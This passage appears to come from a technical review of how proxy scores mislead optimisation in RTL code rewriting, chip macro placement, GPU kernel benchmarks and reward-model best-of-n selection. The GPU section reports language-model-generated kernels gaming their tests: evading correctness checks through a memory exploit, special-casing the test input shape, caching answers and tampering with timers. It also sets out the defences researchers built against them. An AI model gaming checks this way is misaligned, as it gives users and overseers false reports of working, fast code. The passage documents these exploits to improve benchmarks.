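| RTLLM problems | 18.75% | 22.75% | 20.43% |
| VerilogEval problems | 10.46% | 10.33% | 13.61% |

If a single RTLLM design had all three average improvements, its product of area, delay and power would be about half the reference's. One design usually can't have all three, because the version that is best on one measure does less well on the others. But in several of the printed examples, the same code was best for both area and power. A design with just those two average improvements would have a product about 35 per cent lower than the reference's. If a search reports a reduction of this size on RTLLM, the improvements may be real, but an engineer might have made them anyway.

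Abdelatty and colleagues synthesised the designs with both Yosys and Cadence's Genus, for a 130-nanometre and a 65-nanometre process, and found consistent efficiency scores, so these improvements probably don't come from one weak tool.

### Alpha-RTL and its reward

*Alpha-RTL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain on RTLLM v2.0, an average reduction of 65.1 per cent in the product of area, delay and power. The method trains its model, the open-weight Qwen3-8B, separately on each circuit during the search, whereas most language-model searches leave the model's weights unchanged. In each of 100 steps, it picks four earlier designs from a pool and has the model write four new versions of each, for a total of 1,600 candidates per circuit.

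Each candidate first has to compile and then pass the benchmark's own simulation test. Yosys synthesises the survivors with a 45-nanometre library, and OpenSTA supplies delay and power. The reward is

$$r = 0.1\,r_{\text{syntax}} + 1.0\,r_{\text{tests}} + 10\cdot\frac{A_{\text{ref}}\,D_{\text{ref}}\,P_{\text{ref}}}{A\,D\,P}$$

where A, D and P are the candidate's area, delay and power. A copy of the reference design earns 11.1. Since the product is in the denominator, the reward has no upper limit. A design with half the reference product earns 21.1, and one with 1.4 per cent of it earns about 715.

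Training then makes the higher-scoring versions more likely. Within each group of four, a version's weight grows exponentially with its reward, up to a limit on how unequal the weights may be. If one version scores far above three equal ones, it gets about 81 per cent of the weight, whether its reward is 20 or 700. The limit prevents a broken measurement from having more influence on the update than a real success would. But the model still learns to write designs similar to the one measured wrongly, and the search is more likely to start from that design. If one candidate in 1,000 were faulty, 1,600 independent candidates would include at least one faulty candidate about 80 per cent of the time.

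Alpha-RTL produced a working design for 48 of the 49 problems. On the 44 problems that all four compared methods solved, its designs had a geometric mean of 0.349 times the reference product, compared with 0.739 times for REvolution, the best earlier method in the comparison. Zhou and colleagues took the figures for the earlier methods from the COEVO paper but left out COEVO itself, which had the best product in that paper on 43 of 49 designs. COEVO's product was 21 per cent of the reference on an accumulator and 18 per cent on a Booth multiplier, while Alpha-RTL's was 76 and 69 per cent.

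Zhou and colleagues say they tested correctness only by simulation. They name a formal equivalence check as the next step, along with more accurate timing from OpenROAD or commercial tools. All their figures come from synthesis. They also say that OpenSTA reports a floor delay of 0 picoseconds for a small number of designs, and that the product then reflects only the area. They don't name these designs or say what value the reward used in place of zero.

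Zhou and colleagues add that the floor affects all four methods equally. The delays reported in the COEVO paper don't support this, because none of those for the three earlier methods is below 80 picoseconds. If the floor appeared only in Zhou and colleagues' own runs, it would affect only their own designs.

### An 8-bit adder at 1.4 per cent of the reference

One of Alpha-RTL's results is an 8-bit adder with 0.014 times the reference product. Zhou and colleagues publish only this ratio, not the adder's area, delay or power. They did not make the following check, which is inferred from published figures.

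According to Ping and colleagues, the reference adder has an area of 48.94 square micrometres, a delay of 0.31 nanoseconds and a power of 29.0 microwatts. If the area and power stayed the same, the new delay would have to be

$$0.014 \times 310\ \text{ps} \approx 4.3\ \text{ps}$$

The same table allows a rough estimate of one gate's delay in this library. The 16-bit reference adder takes 590 picoseconds, so each of the eight extra bits adds about 35. If the carry passes through one or two gates per bit, a gate takes very roughly 17 to 35 picoseconds. A delay of 4.3 picoseconds is a fraction of one gate's delay. One gate wouldn't be enough to compute the sum, because its top bit depends on all 16 input bits, more than any ordinary library gate can take.

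Smaller area and lower power don't explain the ratio either. Even if both had halved, the delay would have to be about 17 picoseconds. The four searches in the COEVO paper all ended with the same adder, which takes 270 picoseconds and has a worse product of area, delay and power than the reference. At that delay, area times power would have to fall to 1.6 per cent of the reference value to give the reported ratio. If area and power shrank by the same factor, the adder would cover 6.2 square micrometres, while the smallest 3-bit comparator in the table covers 11.7.

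Alpha-RTL's result for a 16-bit adder is also inconsistent with its 8-bit result. Chaining two 8-bit adders makes a 16-bit adder with about twice the area, delay and power, so the product of the three is about eight times as large. The reference designs match this closely, with products of 440 for the 8-bit adder and 3,513 for the 16-bit one. Two copies of the new 8-bit adder should therefore have about 0.014 times the product of the 16-bit reference, but Alpha-RTL's best 16-bit adder had 0.872 times.

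A mismatch between tool setups is too small to explain the reported 98.6 per cent improvement. In Zhou and colleagues' own setup, the unchanged reference adder takes 340 picoseconds and uses 16.8 microwatts. Comparing its power-delay product with the published one would make it look only 37 per cent better. The reference adder was also above the delay floor. If something went wrong, it was probably in the measurement of the new design.

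The new adder may have hit the floor, or its power reading may have been missing. Zhou and colleagues mention both kinds of failed report when they compare the two setups. The test might also have accepted a circuit that doesn't add correctly, or the figure might be a misprint. The COEVO paper seems to contain a similar misprint. Its table lists a small controller's delay as 0.02 nanoseconds, but according to its text the delay fell by 22.2 per cent from 0.18 nanoseconds, which would make it 0.14.

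Alpha-RTL's ratio for that controller is 0.011. Even with COEVO's area and power, reaching that ratio would require a delay of about 9 picoseconds. These two figures are a reason to inspect the netlists and reports, but they aren't evidence of cheating. The researchers prompted the model to reduce the product, and nothing in the paper suggests that they or the model tried to mislead anyone.

The average doesn't depend on these two circuits alone. Counting both as no improvement lowers the average reduction from 65.1 to 57 per cent. Six of the 44 ratios are below 0.1, and counting all six as no improvement leaves a reduction of 46 per cent, still well above REvolution's 26.1. Some of those six reductions may be real. For a pipelined 64-bit adder with a ratio of 0.094, COEVO also found a large reduction, to a ratio of 0.12.

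### The C910 leading-zero unit

One gain in the same paper has a visible cause. The XuanTie C910 is an open-source processor core, and one of its floating-point units predicts how many leading zeros a result will have. In the original code, the last stage finds the first 1 in a 24-bit word using a single list of 24 cases, which Yosys turns into a long chain of gates. Alpha-RTL's best version splits the word into six groups of four bits. It finds the first group that contains a 1, then the position within that group, so the signal passes through far fewer gates in series.

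| C910 leading-zero unit, after synthesis (130 nm) | Original | Best version | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 2,191 ps | 1,315 ps | 40% |
| Area | 1,553 µm² | 1,051 µm² | 32% |
| Area × delay | 3.40 million | 1.38 million | 59.4% |

Neither figure is close to zero, and grouping is a well-known way to shorten such a chain. The reward for this unit did not include power, so the change in power is unknown. The 59.4 per cent figure comes from the top of the range Zhou and colleagues saw during development. In four runs they analysed for consistency, the average best reward corresponds to a reduction of about 52 per cent.

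The evidence for correctness is weaker. Zhou and colleagues call the result a "functional-equivalence claim", but the test compares the new version with the original on about 1,050 of the roughly 560 trillion possible combinations of two 24-bit numbers and a mode bit. Of the inputs tested, 800 were random and most of the rest were chosen to be difficult.

The area and delay reported after synthesis may also belong to a smaller circuit than the one that passed the test. The printed code uses six copies of an existing C910 cell to detect whether a group contains a one, but it leaves the cells' output ports unconnected and reads the signals inside the cells by name. Simulators allow this, but synthesis tools may not. Altera's *Error (10207): Verilog HDL error at &lt;file&gt;* explains that Quartus doesn't support such names outside simulation. If Yosys treated them as unconnected signals, it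 could have deleted logic that the simulated circuit needs. Zhou and colleagues don't report how Yosys handled the names. Running the same inputs through the synthesised netlist would show whether it still gives the right outputs. The delay of the wires between the six groups would remain unknown, because nobody has published a layout of the new version.

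## Chip placement: wirelength scores against routed results

Research on chip placement offers better evidence about layouts than research on rewriting RTL code. Placement searches also use quick scores, but several groups have routed the results, so their data show how well a score predicts the finished layout. The candidates differ in where the circuit's parts are placed, not in their RTL code, so the findings apply to RTL search only by analogy.

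### A cost with no timing in it

Macro placement is the task of positioning memories and other large circuit blocks before the tools arrange the much smaller standard cells around them. In 2021 a Google team that included Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie published a reinforcement-learning method for this task in *Nature*. Google later released the program as Circuit Training and named the method AlphaChip.

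Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, describe how the program works. (They revised the paper heavily in 2025, and the results below come from that revision unless stated otherwise.) The program divides the chip's area into a grid and gathers the standard cells into clusters. It puts the macros on the grid one at a time, then positions the clusters with a method that treats connections roughly like springs. Finally it computes a proxy cost, and the learning algorithm receives the negative of that cost as its reward:

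$$\text{proxy cost} = W + 0.5\,D + 0.5\,C$$

W estimates wire length, D estimates the density of cells and macros, and C estimates how much wires compete for the same routing space. Lower values are better. The released program gives density a weight of 1.0 by default, but Cheng and colleagues used 0.5 on the advice of Google engineers.

Wirelength makes up only a small part of the total cost. For one placement of BlackParrot, a four-core processor, the three components were 0.054 for wirelength, 0.711 and 0.936. These give a cost of 0.878, of which wirelength accounts for 6 per cent.

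The cost has no term for slack. Because W adds up the lengths of all the connections, a placement can score well by shortening thousands of wires that don't limit timing while lengthening the few on the critical path. The cost also leaves out the length of wires inside a cluster. In one version of Ariane, a smaller processor, about 785 clusters stood for roughly 100,000 cells. The *Nature* paper describes linking parts of the circuit according to how many registers lie between them, which would have given the program some information about timing. According to Cheng and colleagues, the released version uses only direct connections.

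Three of the *Nature* paper's co-authors, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, replied to the original 2023 assessment in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They argue that the density and congestion weights probably need adjusting for older manufacturing processes. Google used the method on chips at 7 nanometres and below. Factories often print the densest layers of such chips in several passes, so routing problems begin at a lower density than in a 45-nanometre process.

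### Six placements of BlackParrot

Cheng and colleagues tested three openly available designs. Ariane has 133 macros, BlackParrot has 220, and MemPoolGroup has 324 macros and more than 2.5 million standard cells. They laid out each design in a 45-nanometre research kit, in ASAP7 and in a commercial 12-nanometre process.

Every macro placement went through the same commercial flow. Cadence's layout program, Innovus, discarded any earlier standard-cell positions, placed the cells from scratch, built the clock tree, routed the wires and made a final round of repairs. The timing figures were taken after those repairs, whereas the figures in the *Nature* paper come from an earlier stage, when the layout tool had done only global routing.

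Goldie and colleagues had objected that the 2023 experiments ran AlphaChip without pre-training it on other chips, and with too little computing power and training. The revised experiments include a version of AlphaChip that Google had pre-trained on 20 blocks of its own chips. They also use about ten times as many processes to collect experience as the 2023 experiments did, and twice the suggested number of training rounds.

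The main method compared with AlphaChip was simulated annealing, a much older method that makes random changes, keeps those that improve the score and sometimes accepts one that worsens it. Cheng and colleagues ran 80 annealing searches in parallel and, nine times during the run, replaced the others with copies of the best eight. The comparison also included Cadence's macro placer, placements by engineers, and RePlAce, an academic program that spreads cells apart as if they were electric charges.

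| BlackParrot, 45 nm, after post-route optimisation | Proxy cost | Routed wire | WNS | TNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | −230 ps | −3,012.8 ns |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 m | −230 ps | −1,486.5 ns |
| Cadence's macro placer | 1.024 | 23.1 m | −144 ps | −356.2 ns |
| AlphaChip, trained from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 m | −205 ps | −1,203.4 ns |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 m | −191 ps | −868.0 ns |
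| Human engineers | 1.263 | 25.9 m | −97 ps | −321.9 ns |

The placement with the best proxy cost has the worst total negative slack (TNS), and the one with the worst proxy cost has the best TNS. In 13 of the 15 possible pairs of placements, the one with the better proxy cost has the worse TNS.

The annealing and human placements have the same wirelength component, 0.054, although the annealing layout ended up with 12 per cent more wire. Their proxy costs therefore differ only in the density and congestion components. But the router completed both layouts without breaking the factory's spacing rules, so the human placement's higher proxy cost came from crowding that the commercial tools could handle.

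The ninefold difference in TNS exaggerates the difference in speed. With a clock period of 1,300 picoseconds, the slowest path takes 1,530 picoseconds in the annealing layout and 1,397 in the human one, so the annealing layout needs a clock period about 10 per cent longer than the human one does. Its TNS is so much worse mainly because far more endpoints miss the timing deadline, or miss it by more.

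BlackParrot at 45 nanometres is an extreme case. In ASAP7, annealing again had the lowest proxy cost for this processor, but its TNS of −424.8 nanoseconds was much better than pre-trained AlphaChip's −1,448.6 and not far behind the engineers' −356.6. Still, the placement with the lowest proxy cost did not have the best TNS in any of the nine combinations of design and process.

Chance affects these comparisons too. Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on Ariane in ASAP7. The proxy costs all fell between 0.934 and 0.965, while TNS ranged from −59.9 to −355.0 nanoseconds. Three of the runs used the same random seed, and their TNS still ranged from −164.1 to −355.0. They also clustered Ariane's cells in five slightly different ways and ran annealing on each version. Four layouts missed the target clock period by 95 to 104 picoseconds and the fifth by 398, although its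 proxy cost was at most 2 per cent higher than the others'. A single row in the BlackParrot table could therefore change considerably if someone repeated the run.

### Correlation among thirty good placements

A comparison of six different programs can't separate the quality of the score from other differences between the programs. Cheng and colleagues therefore also took 30 placements of Ariane in ASAP7, all from AlphaChip trained from scratch and all with a proxy cost below 1.0, and put them through the full flow. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation:

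$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

| Measure after post-route optimisation | Correlation with proxy cost | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Routed wirelength | 0.402 | 70% |
| Power | 0.320 | 66% |
| TNS | 0.090 | 55% |
| Standard-cell area | 0.058 | 53% |
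| WNS | 0.051 | 53% |

With 30 placements, the correlation between two unrelated measures would fall between about −0.25 and 0.25 in 95 per cent of samples. The correlations for wirelength and power are clearly above zero, but those for timing and area could be due to chance.

Goldie and colleagues point out that the 2023 version of this test found weak but positive correlations with every measure except area, which they treat as a fixed limit and don't optimise. They add that machine learning often works with weak proxies, such as the noisy signal language models learn from when they guess the next word.

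Proxy cost predicts routed wirelength better than it predicts TNS. If costs and results are roughly normally distributed, the Kendall correlation of 0.402 for wirelength corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.59, and the 0.090 for TNS corresponds to 0.14. Choosing placements by proxy cost would then give 59 per cent of the wirelength reduction that choosing by routed wirelength itself would achieve. For TNS, the figure would be 14 per cent, so the optimiser would still improve timing on average, but only slightly.

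The objection about old processes has weakened somewhat since 2024. The original test used Ariane at 45 nanometres, and the revised one uses a 7-nanometre kit. The weighted score's correlation with routed wirelength rose from 0.257 to 0.402, as Goldie and colleagues might have expected, but its correlation with worst negative slack (WNS) fell from 0.200 to 0.051. Nobody tuned the weights for the newer kit, but doing so might not help timing much. Wirelength, density and congestion individually had correlations of 0.019, 0.023 and 0.149 with total negative slack (TNS), and a weighted sum can do much better than its parts only if their errors cancel.

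Goldie and colleagues also criticise how the sample was chosen. The 2023 test included only placements with a proxy cost below 0.9, which excluded most of the 2023 paper's main results, and the paper doesn't explain the limit. The revised test uses a limit of 1.0 and again covers only one design.

The criticism is statistically correct, because restricting the range of costs lowers the correlation. If the spread in cost among the 30 placements were 41 per cent of the spread among all placements, a correlation of 0.14 among the 30 would be compatible with about 0.33 overall. The proxy may therefore distinguish terrible placements from decent ones fairly well.

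But an optimiser has to choose among decent placements, and all nine training runs on Ariane ended with costs below 0.97, so the relevant correlation is the one in the restricted sample. A wider range of costs doesn't always improve the correlation. The BlackParrot placements had costs from 0.878 to 1.263, and ranking them by cost almost completely reversed their order by routed results.

In smaller samples from the same paper, agreement between proxy cost and TNS varies widely. They put 31 of 36 pairs (86 per cent) in the same order in the nine training runs, far above the 55 per cent implied by the published correlation of 0.090. They agreed on 29 of 45 pairs (64 per cent) among ten annealing runs on the same design, and on 5 of 10 among five AlphaChip runs that started from different cell positions. The published correlation is the best single estimate because it has the largest sample,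 but it shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of the proxy, even for Ariane.

### Production placements at Google

A weak score does less damage when someone checks the finished placements. Goldie and colleagues describe a blind comparison from May 2020 on 20 blocks of Google's TPU, its chip for machine learning. The engineer responsible for each block ranked anonymous placements by their final quality metrics, and a panel of seven experts then reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip produced the best placement most often, followed by human experts and then two commercial programs. It beat one commercial program on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. It beat the other on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4.

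Google later used 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive TPU generations. Goldie and colleagues say the chip designers took a long time to trust the method, even after it began to outperform human experts on the metrics.

This is evidence that a search that optimises the proxy can produce good layouts for the kind of chip it was developed on. It is consistent with a weak correlation between proxy cost and the final metrics, because the engineers ranked the placements by those metrics and not by proxy cost. Outsiders can't check the comparison, since the TPU blocks are confidential and the commercial vendors' licences forbid publishing results. Goldie and colleagues also don't say what stage the layouts had reached when the engineers ranked them, though the *Nature* metrics were measured before detailed routing.

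Goldie and colleagues also cite AutoDMP, a placement program from Nvidia, in support of the proxy. Its developers used similar estimates of wirelength, density and congestion and found that they correlated with final metrics. Another group has since tested AutoDMP independently.

### Macro wirelength and final timing

Many placement programs use an even simpler score. The half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL) of a connection, or net, is the width plus the height of the smallest box around its pins, and the total for a design is

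$$\text{HPWL} = \sum_{\text{nets}} \left[(x_{\max} - x_{\min}) + (y_{\max} - y_{\min})\right]$$

Macro HPWL estimates wirelength using only the pins on macros and the fixed connections at the edge of the block, so a program can compute it before placing any standard cells. *Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared this score with final results. Its benchmark, ChiPBench, contains 20 circuits, eight of which have macros. The researchers ran six placement programs, inserted the results into the open-source OpenROAD flow and took each design through routing.

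The table shows their results for a version of Ariane, with both wirelengths relative to those of OpenROAD's default macro placer.

| Ariane, open-source flow | Macro HPWL | Routed wirelength | Final TNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDMP | 0.31 | 0.83 | −1,914 ns |
| DREAMPlace | 0.41 | 0.93 | −690 ns |
| WireMask-EA | 0.42 | 0.96 | −329 ns |
| ChiPFormer | 0.47 | 0.96 | −861 ns |
| Simulated annealing | 0.63 | 0.98 | −650 ns |
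| OpenROAD default | 1.00 | 1.00 | −597 ns |
| MaskPlace | 1.65 | 1.15 | −245 ns |

AutoDMP had the shortest macro wirelength and by far the worst timing, while MaskPlace had the longest macro wirelength and the best timing. In 17 of the 21 pairs of methods, the one with the shorter macro wirelength (HPWL) had the worse total negative slack (TNS). Measuring wirelength on the finished layout didn't make it a better guide to timing. The method with the shorter routed wirelength had the worse TNS in 18 of the pairs.

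The repair step may account for part of AutoDMP's poor timing. Wang and colleagues explain that the tools added fewer buffers to its layout, which kept area and power low but left slow paths unrepaired. With a different repair program, the difference between AutoDMP and the others might be smaller.

Over the whole benchmark, WireMask-EA reduced macro HPWL by 35 per cent compared with the OpenROAD default, but its routed wires were 10 per cent longer. AutoDMP shortened the routed wires by 5 per cent but increased the total timing violation by 54 per cent. MaskPlace increased macro HPWL by 68 per cent but reduced the violation by 2 per cent.

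HPWL over all cells correlated very strongly with routed wirelength in these tests, but wirelength correlated only weakly with WNS and TNS, so a more complete wirelength score doesn't solve the problem by itself. When DREAMPlace placed the standard cells instead of the macros, HPWL was 2 per cent shorter than with OpenROAD's placer, but the total timing violation was 4.7 times as large and there were 5.3 times as many violating paths. OpenROAD's placer may have had an advantage because it was running in its own flow, while the other programs' results had to be converted between file formats.

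### Estimates from a different placement tool

*EGGPlacer* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more controlled test of wirelength scores. The program starts from random macro positions and refines them step by step with a diffusion model, a kind of neural network also used to generate images. At each step, it can adjust the positions using guidance from a quick trial placement of the standard cells by DREAMPlace and from a prediction of the chip's temperature.

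Zhou and colleagues ran the program with both kinds of guidance, with each alone and with neither, on 20 designs from the ChiPBench suite. They averaged each result over three random seeds and compared three wirelength estimates with the wirelength after routing. They also divided every figure by the average for its design. Without that step, the estimates would have seemed to predict routed wirelength very well just because both are higher for larger circuits.

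| Wirelength estimate | Rank correlation with routed wirelength, all 80 results | Average within each design |
|---|---|---|
| Macros only | −0.474 | −0.420 |
| All cells, placed by DREAMPlace | 0.660 | 0.520 |
| All cells, placed by the final flow | 0.918 | 0.880 |

The correlations are Spearman coefficients, which compare positions in a ranking instead of counting pairs. Lower macro-only scores tended to go with longer routed wires. Zhou and colleagues warn against treating this as a general law. Much of the negative correlation probably comes from one change in the test, which was to switch on only the guidance from trial placements. This raised macro HPWL by 42 per cent on average and shortened the routed wires by 6 per cent, because it moved macros to leave suitable space for standard cells. With other programs, the relation could be weaker or positive.

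The difference between the other two estimates is more surprising, since both count every cell and come from programs that use similar mathematics. The estimate from the final flow identified the variant with the shortest routed wires in 18 of the 20 designs, while the DREAMPlace estimate did so in only 8. The final flow keeps the macros where they are but places the standard cells again with its own program, so the DREAMPlace estimate is based on standard-cell positions that the finished layout doesn't use.

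Comparing programs by estimated wirelength can also give the wrong ranking. DREAMPlace used alone had a 7 per cent lower wirelength than EGGPlacer by its own estimate, but its routed wires were 10 per cent longer.

All these correlations are with routed wirelength, which is still a proxy for speed. Zhou and colleagues published no slack figures and listed scores for WNS and TNS as future work. In the ChiPBench results, predicting wirelength accurately was not enough to predict timing.

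### Small wirelength gains late in a search

The final stage of a search often brings gains of only a few per cent, and it is uncertain whether gains that small improve or worsen timing. *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes C2FPlace, a program that keeps a population of placements. It repeatedly removes a random subset of blocks from a good placement and puts them back where they add the least HPWL. A last tuning stage then moves the blocks that define the edges of the nets' bounding boxes and accepts a change only if the total HPWL falls.

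Liu and colleagues tested the program on five small circuits in ASAP7, where it positioned the standard cells themselves. The table shows what the last stage added.

| Circuit | HPWL | Total timing violation after placement |
|---|---|---|
| ac97_top | 2.7% lower | 8% larger |
| aes | 1.6% lower | 17% smaller |
| aes_cipher_top | 2.0% lower | 5% smaller |
| des | 2.0% lower | 2% smaller |
| pci_bridge32 | 2.2% lower | 12% larger |

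HPWL fell on all five circuits, but timing got worse on two. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reducing HPWL doesn't always improve timing or power proportionally.

Large differences in HPWL were a much better guide to TNS. The paper compares three other programs with C2FPlace, run with and without its last stage, and the longest HPWL for a circuit is between about two and six times the shortest. Over all five circuits, 46 of the 50 pairs of placements for the same circuit were in the same order by HPWL as by TNS. Range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when the values span a narrow range, would produce this pattern.

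However, HPWL and the timing figures may agree partly because both depend on the positions of the cells. The timing figures come from after placement but before routing, so their wire delays must be estimates based on those positions. When a connection has to detour around a crowded area, both figures can miss the extra length and still agree with each other.

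## The same failure in software speed tests, reward models and evolved circuits

RTLScout, AutoPPA and similar systems stop at synthesis, so their results can't show how the gain after layout changes as a search grows. Researchers have examined similar errors more closely in searches for fast programs on graphics chips, good answers from a language model, and circuits evolved on a real chip.

### GPU kernels and the scripts that time them

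A GPU kernel is a small program that runs one step of a computation, such as a matrix multiplication, in parallel on a graphics chip. An optimiser can time every candidate on the real chip, usually in well under a second, so the score omits nothing as important as the wires in a circuit. Published speeds have still been wrong by large factors because the scripts that test and time the kernels had faults.

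In February 2025 the start-up Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, which translates code from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, into kernels and improves them by evolutionary search. The company claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than plain PyTorch, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). An outside user who tried the system soon reported a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, a reposted press report. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reports that a user who examined the kernels found that some had avoided the correctness check. Sakana confirmed this in a correction and blamed "a memory exploit in the evaluation code".

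*Kevin* (2025) describes a memory fault in KernelBench, a widely used set of kernel problems. Its test script ran the correct PyTorch version first and then the candidate kernel. The candidate's output could be given the same memory, with the right answers still in it, so a kernel that computed only part of the result could pass. *Kevin*'s developers fixed this by running the candidate first.

KernelBench's random test inputs also missed errors. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) used a language model to look for flaws in generated kernels and write a test for each one. It found that KernelBench had overestimated correctness on its simplest problems by 31 per cent, according to *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

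Zhang and colleagues ran their own audit with seven language models, taking the fastest correct kernel from five attempts at each problem. They found the usual baseline was too slow. Recent Nvidia chips have special units for multiplying matrices, and one line of code lets PyTorch use them for ordinary 32-bit numbers at slightly lower precision. KernelBench left that setting off, so a kernel that used the units got credit for a gain available to any PyTorch user. On problems that combine several operations, turning the setting on lowered the average for GPT-5.5, the best model, from 1.67 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88 times. Comparing rewritten RTL code with an original that a weak synthesis tool has optimised poorly leads to the same kind of error.

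The test inputs were also a problem, because they were all random numbers between 0 and 1. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it leaves such inputs unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged if the input had the same shape as in the test. The kernel passed, with a reported speed 374 times PyTorch's. Testing other shapes wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the kernel ran correct code for those. Zhang and colleagues instead kept the shapes and changed the values, by tripling them, shrinking them to a hundredth or reversing their signs.

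A few results like this can distort a benchmark. One 374-fold speed-up raises the geometric mean of 100 problems by 6 per cent, and three raise it by 19 per cent, if those kernels would otherwise have matched PyTorch. On KernelBench's 100 single-operation problems, the new inputs reduced GPT-5.5's average from 1.37 to 1.17. About three such kernels would be enough to explain that drop.

With both corrections, GPT-5.5's average speed relative to PyTorch over all problems fell from 1.43 to 0.88, and no model beat PyTorch on average at any of the three difficulty levels. The baseline alone affected 21.2 per cent of the problems, the inputs alone 11.6 per cent, and both 2.4 per cent. But in a 16-bit number format, for which PyTorch uses the matrix units by default, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63 times PyTorch's speed on the combined operations, so the audit doesn't rule out that language models can write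 fast kernels.

Zhang and colleagues then had two language models inspect the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six, and a manual review found that four of these exploited the test. The final count may be too low, because it leaves out any exploit that either model missed.

In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) ran language-model agents on 235 problems at Nvidia and flagged 14.5 per cent of the submissions for exploiting the speed test. Some kernels did their work outside the timed interval. Others stored the answer during the correctness check and returned it during timing, or altered the timing functions. If every submission had a 14.5 per cent chance of containing an exploit, five independent attempts at a problem would have a 54 per cent chance of including at least one. A script without protection against exploits would often choose that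 kernel, because most of them make the measured time very short.

The Nvidia team's script now supplies fresh inputs and memory addresses for each run, checks that nobody has changed the timing functions, and waits for hidden work to finish. A language model reads every submission, and people review any kernel that might become a new baseline. The team also calculates a lower limit on the running time:

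$$T_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{\text{arithmetic operations}}{\text{peak operations per second}},\; \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}\right)$$

A measured time below this limit triggers an inspection. The rough check on Alpha-RTL's 8-bit adder used similar reasoning, since the adder's implied delay was a fraction of the delay of one gate. A legitimate kernel can also beat the limit, because the limit is based on the sizes of the inputs, not their values, and a kernel may save work when values repeat.

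Newer benchmarks tie the score more closely to real use. *CANN Bench* (2026), for Ascend AI chips, gives credit for speed only if its script can validate the output and trace the measured time to the submitted kernel. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) uses the nearest software equivalent to routing a circuit before publishing its speed. It times each kernel inside the complete framework that runs a language model and checks the accuracy of the model's answers, so any work hidden from a simple timer either lengthens the response time or makes the answers wrong.

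### A reward model's choice among many answers

Developers of language models often score answers with a reward model, a neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers to a question and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Checking whether people prefer the chosen answers is expensive because a precise measurement needs many human judgements.

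Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided that cost in their 2022 study *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a model instead of people to judge answers. They treated the scores of this "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They then trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. A proxy selected the answer it scored highest out of n, and the gold model scored that answer.

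As n grew, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The team fitted this curve to the gold score:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

R is the average gold score of the chosen answers minus the average for all answers, divided by the gold score's standard deviation. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far selection has moved the distribution of answers from the original one. Its formula can be derived using u, the share of ordinary answers that the proxy ranks below a given answer. Ordinary answers are spread evenly over u, with density 1. The best of n has density nu<sup>n−1</sup>, because the other n − 1 answers must all rank lower. Averaging the logarithm of this density over the winners gives KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. The distance d therefore depends only on n, not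 on how good the proxy is.

The coefficient α is the gain per unit of d at the start, and β determines how quickly that rate falls as d grows. The slope α − 2βd is zero at d = α/(2β), where the gain peaks at α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the gain is back to zero. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers per question (n) | Distance d | True gain R |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
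| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gain here peaks at about 150 answers. It then declines slowly because d grows slowly with n, and losing the whole gain would take about 24 million answers.

If β were zero, the true gain would be proportional to d. In the normal model of circuit search, the average layout gain is nearly proportional to d from 10 candidates to 10,000. The measured curve bends down, so independent normal errors can't fully explain it. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the bend to extremal effects, in which strong selection favours answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. A circuit search could produce a similar curve if its top candidates increasingly came from styles for which the synthesis estimate is inaccurate.

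The experiment is convincing partly because the team chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and only then tested it at n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so selection did less damage. With fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance.

The team also tried reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, and fitted a slightly different curve, d(α − β log d). Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL distance than best-of-n selection to get the same improvement. KL distance therefore can't be used to compare how hard two different optimisers have searched, and the number of candidates probably can't either. RTLScout's few hundred designs and Alpha-RTL's 1,600 may involve quite different amounts of selection per candidate.

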